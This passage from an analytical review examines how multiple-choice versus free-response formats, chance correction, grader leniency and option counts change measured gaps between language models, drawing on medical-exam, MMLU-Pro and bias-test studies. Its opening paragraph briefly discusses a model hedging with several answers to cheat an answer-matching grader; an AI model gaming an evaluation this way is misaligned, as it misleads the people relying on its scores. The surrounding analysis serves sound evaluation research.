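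Lower average scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the instructions to give several answers told the models that accuracy was unnecessary. The models may therefore have failed questions they could have answered, whereas a model trying to cheat could hedge only where it expected to fail. How often hedging turned a failing response into a passing one is more relevant. With a yes-or-no verdict, this happened on 0% to 9.4% of the GPQA Diamond questions, depending on the models and the type of question. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of them. Yes-or-no matching is clearly harder to exploit, but even a few points could matter between closely matched models. Khatore and colleagues also used the same instructions for every question, and none of these studies trained a model to beat the matcher.

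Matchers can also make ordinary errors. Chandak and colleagues found that ranks did not change significantly when they switched between three matchers, and they saw no sign that matchers favoured their own responses. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three graders from different companies all agreed on 94.7% of free responses. Complicated answers are harder to grade. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system built to check responses against references, outperformed earlier systems with 93% accuracy across four benchmarks.

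Matchers can also disregard the reference when it conflicts with what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether models still graded by the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of four datasets. Errors in real answer keys are rarely as absurd as a random replacement, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ when the wrong reference was plausible. When a test's key contains errors, such a matcher partly acts as a judge, relying on its own knowledge of the answer.

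Questions with several right answers cause the largest errors. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied answers to factual questions whose lists of reference answers were often incomplete. People checked 400 of the answers by looking up the facts. A yes-or-no matcher given only the reference answers scored correct answers about 0.20 too low on average and wrong answers about 0.03 too high.

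Let a be the share of right answers that a matcher rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A model that is right on a share s of the questions then scores

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b).

If a and b are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With Feng and colleagues' figures, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15.5. A matcher this strict shrinks the gap almost as much as blind guessing among four options, which would leave 15 points.

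Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the grader evidence from Wikipedia when the references didn't settle the matter. The average shortfall on correct answers fell to 0.08, while the average score for wrong ones rose to 0.07, which would shrink the 20-point gap to about 17. Chandak and colleagues accept that their validation doesn't cover such questions. *It is time to move on from MCQs*, a summary of their work, recommends writing questions specific enough to have one answer, or listing all the correct ones. For tasks such as translation, summarisation, proofs and programming, where no list could be complete, they recommend other methods, such as running the code or grading against detailed criteria.

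## Medical exam questions with the choices withheld

Medical exams are good for comparing the two formats because many of their questions ask for a single diagnosis, drug or next step, which a model can name without seeing any options. The gaps between models also matter in practice, because many hospitals can't let patient data leave their own systems. They need a model small enough to run there, and they want to know how much worse it is than the best large ones.

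An older study, *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025), paired medical multiple-choice questions with free-response versions in a set called FreeMedQA. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39.43 points lower on average without the options. This result is now mostly of historical interest, and three models are too few to show much about the differences between models. But people taking the test also scored 22.29 points lower without the options, so a large drop is not unique to language models.

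### Small and large models from six providers

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. They used 2,576 four-option questions: 1,273 from MedQA (based on the US medical licensing exam), 1,000 from MedMCQA (short questions from Indian entrance exams), and 303 from MedBullets (clinical cases for exam practice). Each model answered every question once with the options and once without them.

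Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free responses using the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer. An independent licensed veterinarian checked 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. Only 25 of the 50 verdicts had marked an answer wrong, so the grader could still be mistaken in roughly one in ten of its rejections.

Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost between 24 and 40 points. The larger model in each pair led by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them, and the lead grew in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice understates the difference between small and large models.

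### The same lead on three scales

That conclusion depends on raw percentage points, and blind guessing shrinks the gaps between models' raw scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't correct the multiple-choice lead for chance, but their supplementary tables contain the scores needed to do it. With four options, the correction divides the lead by 0.75, which raises it from 10.1 points to about 13.5, almost exactly the free-response lead.

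| Smaller and larger model | Lead with options | Lead with options, chance-corrected | Lead in free response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 6.4 | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 21.8 | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 12.3 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
| MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 7.3 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
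| Average | 10.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 |

After the correction, withholding the options increases the lead in only two of the six pairs. The lead falls by almost 6 points for the Llama models, rises by almost 6 for the Qwen models, and hardly changes in the other four pairs.

In log-odds, the lead shrinks. The larger models average 87.3% with the options and 57.6% without them, and the smaller ones average 77.2% and 44.2%. The lead is then

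with options: ln(0.873/0.127) − ln(0.772/0.228) = 0.71

in free response: ln(0.576/0.424) − ln(0.442/0.558) = 0.54.

Correcting the multiple-choice scores for chance before taking log-odds raises the first figure to 0.76, so the lead still shrinks. For the same answers, then, the gap grows, stays level or shrinks when the options are withheld, depending on the scale.

The simple model of a score helps explain why the larger and smaller models both gained about 19 points from the options, beyond what blind guessing would give. Of the questions they failed in free response, the larger models got the equivalent of 70% right once they had the options, and the smaller ones 59%. So the larger models seem to use options better, but they had fewer failed questions to use them on (42% of the total, against 56%), and the two effects cancel.

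Nananukul and Kejriwal's advice to hospitals still holds in one sense, because the raw multiple-choice scores understate the larger model's lead. They suggest that it can answer only 10 more of every 100 of these questions than the smaller model, but a hospital should expect about 13 more if the models answer unaided. Guessing is enough to explain that difference, so it isn't evidence that small models are especially good at exploiting options.

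According to the supplement to their paper, the widening disappears on the odds scale because the multiple-choice scores are close to the ceiling. The widening is also statistically fragile because there are only six pairs. Its p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if the format made no difference) is 0.025 uncorrected and 0.068 after the stricter of two corrections for the paper's thirteen main tests.

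Some models also changed rank, which a change of scale alone can't explain. When the options were withheld, MedGemma 27B fell from fifth of the twelve models to eighth, and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh.

### Unsuitable questions and missing reasoning

Nananukul and Kejriwal used all 2,576 questions in both formats and do not describe removing those that can't be answered without the options. One MedMCQA stem reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody could answer without seeing the statements.

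*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many such questions there are. It used GPT-4.1 to check which questions would still have one clear answer without their options. This left 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 in MedMCQA, or 72%. The problem should therefore be small on MedQA and large on MedMCQA, which fits the leads on the separate tests.

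| Test | Lead with options | Lead with options, chance-corrected | Lead in free response | Lead in log-odds, with options → free response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 8.8 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 0.87 → 0.59 |
| MedMCQA | 10.8 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 0.60 → 0.49 |
| MedBullets | 13.4 | 17.9 | 15.4 | 0.80 → 0.62 |

The free-response lead is larger than the chance-corrected lead on MedQA, where almost every question works without options, but smaller on MedMCQA. If 28% of the MedMCQA questions are unanswerable without their options, and every model fails them, the lead on the remaining questions is 11.8/0.72, or about 16 points. That would exceed the 14.3 points in the table, although the lead with options might also change if those questions were dropped. Removing them would probably have strengthened Nananukul and Kejriwal's case when the lead is measured in points, but it would be less likely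 to reverse the result in log-odds, where the lead shrinks even on MedQA.

A difference in reasoning weakens the evidence from these questions. With the options, Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode and about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt. Without them, it used about 530. The larger model in the pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus, dropped only from about 2,600 to 2,000. The smaller model apparently lost most of its written reasoning along with the options, and the larger model's lead grew more in this pair than in any other. Across the other five pairs, the average lead falls from 14.5 points with the options, after chance correction, to 13.2 in free response.

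The same problem affects the claim that medically specialised models rely more on the options. The two MedGemma models had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. But MedGemma 27B used only about 180 tokens per question in free response, including the question itself, so it can't have written much reasoning. It used about nine times as many with the options, though some of those came from the longer prompt. On MedBullets, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drops, and neither is a medical model.

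### Rebuilding the question from its options

All three tests are public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. To look for signs of this, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge decided whether the new question meant the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 9.3%.

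Medical knowledge may help explain a figure as high as a quarter, because a model can often use it to infer the unseen question from the options. Cocchieri and colleagues give an example in which the options are a foot brace, joint fusion in the forefoot, reassurance, and surgery on a joint capsule in the foot. GPT-5 mini worked out that the question probably concerned a baby whose foot turns inwards. It correctly chose reassurance because the flexible form of the condition usually resolves without treatment. Its prompt had told it to recall the answer from training, but its written reasoning relied on ordinary medical knowledge.

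Nananukul and Kejriwal treat reconstruction as a sign of familiarity rather than proof of memorisation, and their checks support that caution. They had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 of them could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail copied from an original. This is weak evidence, because the prompt told the models not to invent patient details. In a better check, the models had to complete the second half of 180 questions. Naming the test a question came from should help a model that has memorised the question, but the completions overlapped with the originals about equally either way (22.4 and 22.3 on a 100-point scale).

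Models scored higher on the questions they could rebuild. The difference was 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without them, but in log-odds it was almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.59. Easy questions are probably also easier to rebuild, which would produce such a difference without any memorisation. On the same question, models that had rebuilt it were not significantly more likely to answer correctly than models that had not.

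There is also no sign that memory explains the larger models' lead. On questions that only the larger model of a pair got right, it rebuilt the question less often than usual, by 6.5 points on average. If its lead came mainly from remembered questions, it should have rebuilt these more often than usual. This doesn't rule memory out, because these questions are presumably also harder to rebuild.

### Small models that score higher without the options

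In March 2026, at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Cocchieri and colleagues reported nearly the opposite conclusion about small models. They tested eleven models on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. After removing unsuitable questions, they had GPT-4.1 reword the last sentence of each question, so that "Which of the following is the correct next action?" became "What is the correct next action?" They left the description of the patient unchanged.

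The five larger models (three with at least 20 billion parameters and two closed models of unknown size) average 86.3% with the options and 82.4% without them. The six small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, average 63.0% with the options and 70.9% without them, and each of the six improves by 5 to 12 points. Removing the options therefore narrows the gap between the groups from 23.3 points to 11.6. The gap also narrows if the multiple-choice scores are corrected for chance (from 31.0 points to 11.6) and when measured in log-odds (from 1.30 to 0.66). Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence that multiple choice exaggerates the differences between models.

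However, it is strange for a model to do better without the options. If the small models could really solve 70.9% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, they should score 78% with the options. For their score to fall to 63%, the options would have to mislead them on about a fifth of the questions they can solve. Trouble with the option letters doesn't explain the drop, because all six small models scored lower still when Cocchieri and colleagues removed the letters and had the models write out the chosen option.

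Distractors may well mislead small models, but the grading may also explain the result. The first judge, Qwen3-32B, was given the free response and the four original options, and picked the option that matched best. If none matched, a stronger judge, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the response was a valid alternative, and valid alternatives counted as correct. Because the first judge still used the options, a response too vague to pass by itself could be marked correct if it was closer to the right option than to the other three.

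The procedure can also be fairer than comparing answers with a single reference. In one case, GPT-5 mini recommended an antihistamine eye drop for an allergy and named olopatadine as an example. The judge matched this to ketotifen, a similar drug and the only one of its kind among the options. A strict grader might have rejected this sensible treatment.

Other verdicts are harder to defend. One question depended on an image that GPT-5 mini couldn't see. The model guessed iron-deficiency anaemia, which matched none of the options, and the second judge accepted this as a valid alternative. A medical expert who reviewed 200 of the second judge's verdicts found about 81% fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable. But at most 10% of responses in any dataset reached that judge, so its errors can explain only a point or two. Human checkers agreed with the first judge's choice of matching option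 in 95.5% of 300 cases, but that doesn't establish that the responses were good enough by themselves.

Three models appear in both studies, and each study also includes a different version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives their scores on MedQA, where the two sets of questions are almost identical.

| Model | With options, Nananukul and Kejriwal | With options, Cocchieri and colleagues | Free response, Nananukul and Kejriwal | Free response, Cocchieri and colleagues |
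| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6% | 91.8% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 85.8% | 62.0% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 61.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 73.0% |

With the options, the GPT-OSS models score almost the same in both studies, but their free-response scores differ by more than 20 points between the studies. The missing filter can't explain this gap, since it would have removed only 14 of the 1,273 questions. The remaining possible explanations are the rewording, the amount of reasoning and the grading. Cocchieri and colleagues told their ordinary models to reason step by step in free response, which probably helped the Llama and MedGemma models. This is less likely to explain the gap for the GPT-OSS models, which are trained to reason anyway.

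MedGemma 4B's two scores differ by 20 points even with the options shown, which is hard to explain. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed the model through a third-party service, so something besides the question format may differ. Excluding the MedGemma pair barely changes the results. The other five pairs have an average lead of 14.2 points on multiple choice after chance correction and 14.1 points in free response.

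The studies differ on whether withholding the options widens or narrows the gap between GPT-OSS 120B and the small Llama model. The gap grows from 23 points to 33 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's data but shrinks from 30 points to 17 in Cocchieri and colleagues' data.

More generous grading could produce much of that contrast. For each of the four models in the table, between 53% and 67% of the failures in the other study would have to become passes to match Cocchieri and colleagues' free-response scores. Weak models gain most from such a change because they have more failures to convert. If 60% of every model's failures became passes, each gap would shrink to 40% of its size. Reversing that would widen Cocchieri and colleagues' free-response gap from 11.6 points to 29, close to their chance-corrected gap of 31.0. This rough estimate suggests that the two studies differ mainly in what counts as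 a correct free response, and much less in how the options affect the gap.

A third study, *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also matched responses to the options. It gave seven models the facts of 1,035 medical cases over several turns of conversation, then asked for a diagnosis with or without options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. GPT-5 mini graded the free responses by deciding which option, if any, described the same diagnosis. The study includes two pairs of smaller and larger medical models.

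| Models compared | Gap in points, with options → free response | Gap with options, chance-corrected | Gap in log-odds, with options → free response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, six pairs | 10.1 → 13.4 | 13.5 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| Cocchieri and colleagues, five larger and six small models | 23.3 → 11.6 | 31.0 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Fang and colleagues, MedGemma 27B and MedGemma 1.5 4B on MedQA cases | 20.2 → 19.6 | 26.9 | 0.91 → 0.80 |
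| Fang and colleagues, Med42 70B and Med42 8B on MedQA cases | 12.2 → 7.6 | 16.3 | 0.62 → 0.31 |

In log-odds, the gap between models is smaller in every row when the options are withheld, which is the best support these studies give to the claim that multiple-choice benchmarks overstate differences. In chance-corrected points, the gap is about the same in the first row and smaller in the others, but in those other rows the judge matched responses to the options.

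Fang and colleagues had two doctors review a sample of the judge's decisions, and the doctors confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. If that rate held throughout, the true free-response average would be about 39% instead of 57.0%, and the judge would have accepted 29% of the wrong diagnoses. Correcting for this raises the free-response gap to about 28 points for the MedGemma pair, close to its chance-corrected gap of 27, and to about 11 for the Med42 pair, still well below its chance-corrected gap of 16. But the doctors reviewed only 35 accepted diagnoses, so the correction could easily be off by several points.

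## More options and yes-or-no questions: what happens to the distance between models

Many benchmark designers worry that ordinary multiple choice understates the differences between models, because strong models all score near the maximum. They have tried to separate the models again by adding options or by making models judge each option individually.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

In early 2024, most of the best models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They gave MMLU to eight small models and dropped every question that more than four of them got right, which removed 5,886 of the 13,937 questions. They added about 5,200 new questions, mostly university-level science and engineering problems. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question. Reviewers removed more than 2,200 supposed distractors that were actually correct,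 leaving an average of 9.5 options per question.

Model scores were further apart on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about 2 points on MMLU and about 9 on MMLU-Pro. Four weaker models that were within 4 points of each other on MMLU were spread across about 10 points on MMLU-Pro.

These comparisons change both the questions and the number of options at once. Scores by subject help separate the two effects, because some subjects contain only old MMLU questions and others are almost entirely new.

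| Subject | Share of questions from MMLU | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 100% | 51.0% | 51.2% | −0.2 |
| History | 100% | 70.1% | 67.7% | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 63% | 76.1% | 62.8% | 13.3 |
| Psychology | 62% | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.9 |
| Physics | 32% | 74.7% | 61.0% | 13.7 |
| Engineering | 7% | 55.0% | 35.9% | 19.1 |

In law and history, the two models score about the same even with the longer lists of options. The large gaps are all in subjects that need calculation, including mathematics, where most of the questions are old. GPT-4o's advantage might have been in calculation all along, so this isn't a clean experiment. But the pattern suggests that most of the 9-point gap comes from the kind of question and little from the extra options.

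The comparison with small models has another problem. Gemma 7B was one of the eight models used to filter the questions, so its score was bound to fall because the filter removed many questions it had answered correctly, including lucky guesses. Even so, when both models answered without written reasoning, GPT-4o's lead over Gemma 7B grew only from 21 points to 27. After correcting for chance, the lead grew from 28 points to 29, and in log-odds it was 1.39 on both tests. When the models reasoned in writing, the lead grew more, from 26 points to 39, which again suggests that harder problems are the cause.

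The extra options also contain clues, as the options-only scores showed. Raman and colleagues found that harder sets of options can lead some models to exploit the options more.

### The same questions with longer lists

A fairer test adds options without changing the questions. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) does this by giving each question five extra options taken from other questions on the same subject. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with the original five options and 83.1% with ten. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains very little of this drop, because the chance-corrected score also falls, from 92.1% to 81.2%.

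Some of the borrowed options were probably correct. On questions that seemed to ask for an exception, such as "which of these is not ...", the score fell by 24.4 points, compared with 5.9 on the others. Almost any option borrowed from another question can be a right answer to such questions. Bayram therefore warns against treating the lower scores as a better measure of knowledge, and does not recommend using them to rank models. An extra right answer mainly penalises models that know the material, so it tends to shrink the gap between them and weaker ones.

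Bayram tested only one model in both versions, but three other studies allow a comparison of the gaps between models. Eltahir and colleagues, in the answer-pooling study described earlier, merged the options of several questions into one list. *MORABLES* (2025) tests whether models can find the moral of a fable, and *MMAU-Pro* (2025) tests models that process audio. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of eleven models for the three pooled tests, and between two models for the others.

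| Test | Options | Gap in points | Gap after chance correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (reading comprehension), pooled | 4 → 16 | 9.7 → 29.2 | 12.9 → 31.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, pooled | 10 → 30 | 47.4 → 63.6 | 52.7 → 65.8 |
| GPQA, pooled | 4 → 20 | 57.6 → 57.8 | 76.8 → 60.8 |
| MORABLES, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 5 → 8 | 9.2 → 8.6 | 11.5 → 9.8 |
| MMAU-Pro, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3 → 10 | 7.9 → −1.1 | 11.9 → −1.2 |

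Longer option lists clearly widen the gap between models on only two of the five tests. The MMAU-Pro reversal is based on 177 questions, so it could easily be chance. In *MORABLES*, the three options added to go from five to eight were ones that models had not chosen before, so they were unlikely to have much effect.

On GPQA, the weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 31.1% with four options and 29.9% with 20. If it had solved 8% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it should have scored about 13% with 20 options. It could probably rule out options taken from other questions, because an option about a chemical reaction is unlikely to answer a question about black holes. Pooling 20 options therefore doesn't always create a real choice among 20, and the chance correction in the table may be too large.

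Eltahir and colleagues tested whether a long list of options is hard in itself. They kept the QuALITY pool the same size but replaced every distractor with a correct answer from an unrelated group of questions. Every text model then scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. So models can cope with 20 options when most are plainly irrelevant, and the lower pooled scores come from having more plausible alternatives. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) also found that the number of options alone often matters little. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and the Llama models did about equally well with five options and with eleven.

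### One hundred sentences, one with a mistake

Lee and Son (2026) went much further in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They showed models a numbered list of Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing error.

To build the lists, they collected 750 sentences and allowed as distractors only those that three spell checkers all accepted. They also introduced errors into 30 sentences, each of which all three checkers had to reject. For every faulty sentence, they drew random distractors to make lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100, shuffled the order, and repeated this 1,000 times at each length. The easy lists used only simpler sentences as distractors, and the full lists included sentences of every difficulty.

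To measure how much of a model's performance is lost, they define a Bubble Index from the chance-corrected scores c at 4 and 100 options:

BI = 1 − c₁₀₀ / c₄.

An index of 0 means the model does as well with 100 options as with four, and an index of 1 means it falls to chance. HyperCLOVA X Think, a Korean reasoning model, has corrected scores of 0.90 and 0.20 on the full lists, so its index is 1 − 0.20/0.90, or about 0.77.

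On the easy lists, the five models' scores are much further apart with 100 options than with four. They range from 97.7% to 99.98% with four options, and from 71.4% to 99.0% with 100. EXAONE 4.0, another Korean model, drops from 99.8% to 71.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 99.5% to 98.1%.

| Model, full lists | 4 options | 100 options | Bubble Index | Extra choices among the first ten sentences |
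| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 0.13 | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 0.26 | 2.5 points |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 0.34 | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 0.77 | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.82 | 31.2 points |

The spread between the models' scores grows from 18 points with four options to 72 with 100. In chance-corrected log-odds, it grows only from 3.0 to 3.7, so much of the widening comes from scores no longer being close to the maximum. The ranking also changes, which a change of scale can't explain. HyperCLOVA X Think leads A.X 4.0 by 4 points with four options but trails it by 35 with 100.

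Lee and Son interpret the losses as a sign that shortcuts such as elimination had supported the four-option scores. But scores would also fall this way without any shortcuts. Suppose a model fails whenever a correct sentence looks more suspicious to it than the faulty one, and each correct sentence has the same small chance f of doing so. Its score with N options is then

(1 − f)^(N − 1).

A model with f = 0.2% scores 99% with four options and 82% with 100, while a model with f = 2% scores 94% and 14%. The gap grows from 5 points to 68 because the second model makes ten times as many mistakes per sentence, and each extra sentence is another chance to make one. The models really do differ in proofreading ability, and the four-option test makes that difference look small, so a high Bubble Index is weak evidence of exploitation.

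The last column of the table compares how often a model chose one of the first ten sentences with how often the error was there, which was about 10% of the time. HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten in more than 60% of its answers. It had apparently stopped comparing all the sentences, so its 21% is a poor measure of how well it can recognise a spelling error. The Gemini models showed almost no preference for the first ten sentences.

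To check the effect of prompt length, Lee and Son added irrelevant text, such as Korean prose or strings of symbols, before or after the list. For the Gemini models and A.X 4.0, the score with 100 options varied by at most 14 points across the eight kinds of added text. This supports the view that their main difficulty is comparing similar sentences. For HyperCLOVA X Think, the score varied by 47 points on the easy lists.

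A test with 100 sentences has a practical use because people proofread long texts. It is less obvious that someone with a physics question should care how a model handles 100 candidate answers. The study also covers only 30 errors and five models. Its 1,000 repetitions make each score precise for those errors, but they don't show how the models would do on other errors.

Other evidence suggests that handling a list of options is partly a separate skill. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports training models on MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of options. Llama 3.1 did best when the test had the same number of options as its training questions, and Qwen2 usually did best at or near that number. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models do best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order, and that even small changes in the answer's position lower their scores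 substantially. The study attributes this to a reliance on position, but models that had seen the questions in training might behave the same way.

### Judging one answer at a time

A test can avoid a long list of options by asking the model to judge one proposed answer at a time. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned each question from MMLU and ARC Challenge into two true-or-false statements. For the earlier question about heat, light and sound, one statement would give the answer as "energy" and the other as a randomly chosen wrong option, such as "fuel". The model gets credit only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. A model that guesses at random succeeds 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time, the same as with four options.

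All seven models scored lower this way, but the gaps moved in different directions.

| Models compared | Gap on MMLU, four options → true or false | Gap on ARC Challenge, four options → true or false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B and 1.5B | 25.2 → 38.8 | 21.0 → 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | 13.8 → 22.9 | 14.7 → 29.1 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 9.6 → 5.0 | 5.6 → −0.1 |

The chance level is the same in both formats, so correcting for chance can't change the direction of these results. In log-odds, the Qwen gap on MMLU still grows, from 1.5 to 2.9, and the GPT gap still shrinks, from 0.66 to 0.27.

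In ordinary multiple choice, a model only has to find the right option more plausible than the others. When it judges each statement separately, it also needs a consistent standard for how plausible an answer must be to count as true. A model that always finds "energy" more plausible than "fuel", but accepts both, would get full marks if asked to choose between them but none if asked to judge each one. A model that answers "true" every time scores 0%, which is worse than guessing.

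On MMLU, GPT-4o was about level with Qwen2.5 72B when both saw four options (84.7% and 84.0%), but almost 10 points behind on the true-or-false statements (59.5% and 69.1%). A difference in knowledge seems unlikely to appear only when the options are presented separately. GPT-4o may instead have accepted too many statements as true, or rejected too many. The combined score can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

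The wider Qwen gap is also hard to interpret, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 30.3% on the true-or-false version of MMLU, close to chance. It succeeded in both formats on 22.1% of the questions, compared with the roughly 18% expected if success in one format were unrelated to success in the other. Its true-or-false score therefore contains little information about what it knows, much like the side-by-side scores of base models that couldn't use letters. Zhao and colleagues tested only models that answer without extended reasoning, and a reasoning model might compare the proposed answer with alternatives of its own.

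### When several answers may be right

A model also has to decide which options are good enough when a question allows more than one answer. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as the culprit in a detective story. Eight models answered one version that allowed exactly one choice and another that allowed several.

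Allowing several answers lowered every model's score, by 10.6 points on average. Three of the larger models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.8 Flash) lost 4 to 7 points, while the smallest, Qwen 3.5 2B, lost 28. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the smaller models lost more, but size doesn't explain all the differences, since Qwen 3.5 4B also lost no more than 7 points and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.

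The scoring changed along with the instructions. When several answers were allowed, a model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set. With four options there are 15 possible sets, so the chance of guessing correctly falls from 25% to about 7%. Suppose one model can solve 70% of such questions and another 30%, and both guess blindly on the rest. The change would lower the first model's score by 5.5 points and the second's by 12.8. Guessing alone could therefore produce much of the pattern, but not a loss of 28 points, since even a model that guessed on every question would lose only 18.

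Qwen 3.5 2B probably had trouble deciding how many options to choose. On e-CARE, which asks for the more plausible of two causes, it chose exactly the right set only 13.3% of the time when it reasoned in writing. Its average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right set, was 59.6%. If each question has one right answer, choosing both options gives an F1 of 67% but no exact match, so the two scores would fit a model that chose both on about 69% of the questions.

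Salimi and colleagues suggest that small models can rank explanations but lack a reliable sense of how likely each one is. That would be a weakness in medicine, for instance, where a doctor needs to know whether a second diagnosis is still possible. But exact matching gives the same score to a model that chooses the right explanation plus an extra one and a model that misses the right one, so the 28 points overstate how much worse the smallest model became at finding the explanation.

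## Safety tests, news questions and pruned models in two formats

Most of the questions so far have come from exams, where models differ in what they know and can work out. Models also differ in how easily a stereotype or a user's opinion sways them, how well they search the web, and how much compression has damaged them. Three studies from 2026 compared models that differ in these ways, with and without answer options. Some gaps between models were wider without the options, and others were narrower.

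### Bias questions

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five large models 220 questions in both formats. Each model answered every question twice per format, once directly and once by generating three answers in separate calls and combining them in a fourth. The two methods produced almost identical totals, so the scores below pool them.

Sixty of the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each BBQ question follows a short passage about two people and invites a stereotyped answer. Some passages contain the right answer, while others don't settle the question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. When given three options, the models scored between 90.0% (GPT-5.2) and 96.7% (DeepSeek V3.2), a range of 6.7 points. When they answered freely, they scored between 97.5% and 100%, a range of 2.5 points. Gringras concludes that the differences between models on these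 questions occur mainly in multiple choice.

The sample is too small to support that. With 120 answers per model in each format, 6.7 points is eight answers and 2.5 points is three. If every answer were independent, five equally good models would differ by about 5 points with the options and 2 points without them by chance. A chi-squared test of the multiple-choice scores gives a p-value of about 0.2, so even the larger range isn't statistically significant. In the main part of the study, six models answered 800 BBQ questions with options and were 6.6 points apart, which is much more than chance would explain. So the multiple-choice range is probably real, but the evidence that it narrows comes from only 60 questions.

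The free-response scores imply that all five models could answer almost every question, and that the options misled GPT-5.2 on about 9% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 on about 3%. So if the gap between the models does narrow, it is not because strong models exploit the options. About 25 of the 34 wrong multiple-choice answers were to questions whose passage contained the answer, and some of these errors may come from excess caution. In another of Gringras's experiments, models given strict instructions to check for bias answered "unknown" to 31.6% of such questions, up from 9.4%.

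### The change of grader

A program graded the multiple-choice answers by reading the letter, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the free responses. As on the medical exams, a lenient judge could make the differences between the models look smaller than they are.

Even a slightly lenient judge could have produced the whole change. The models gave 34 wrong answers with the options and 5 without them, so wrongly passing 29 of 600 responses, or about 5%, would have been enough. An audit of 30 responses found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but finding no errors in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The auditor was also Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models under test.

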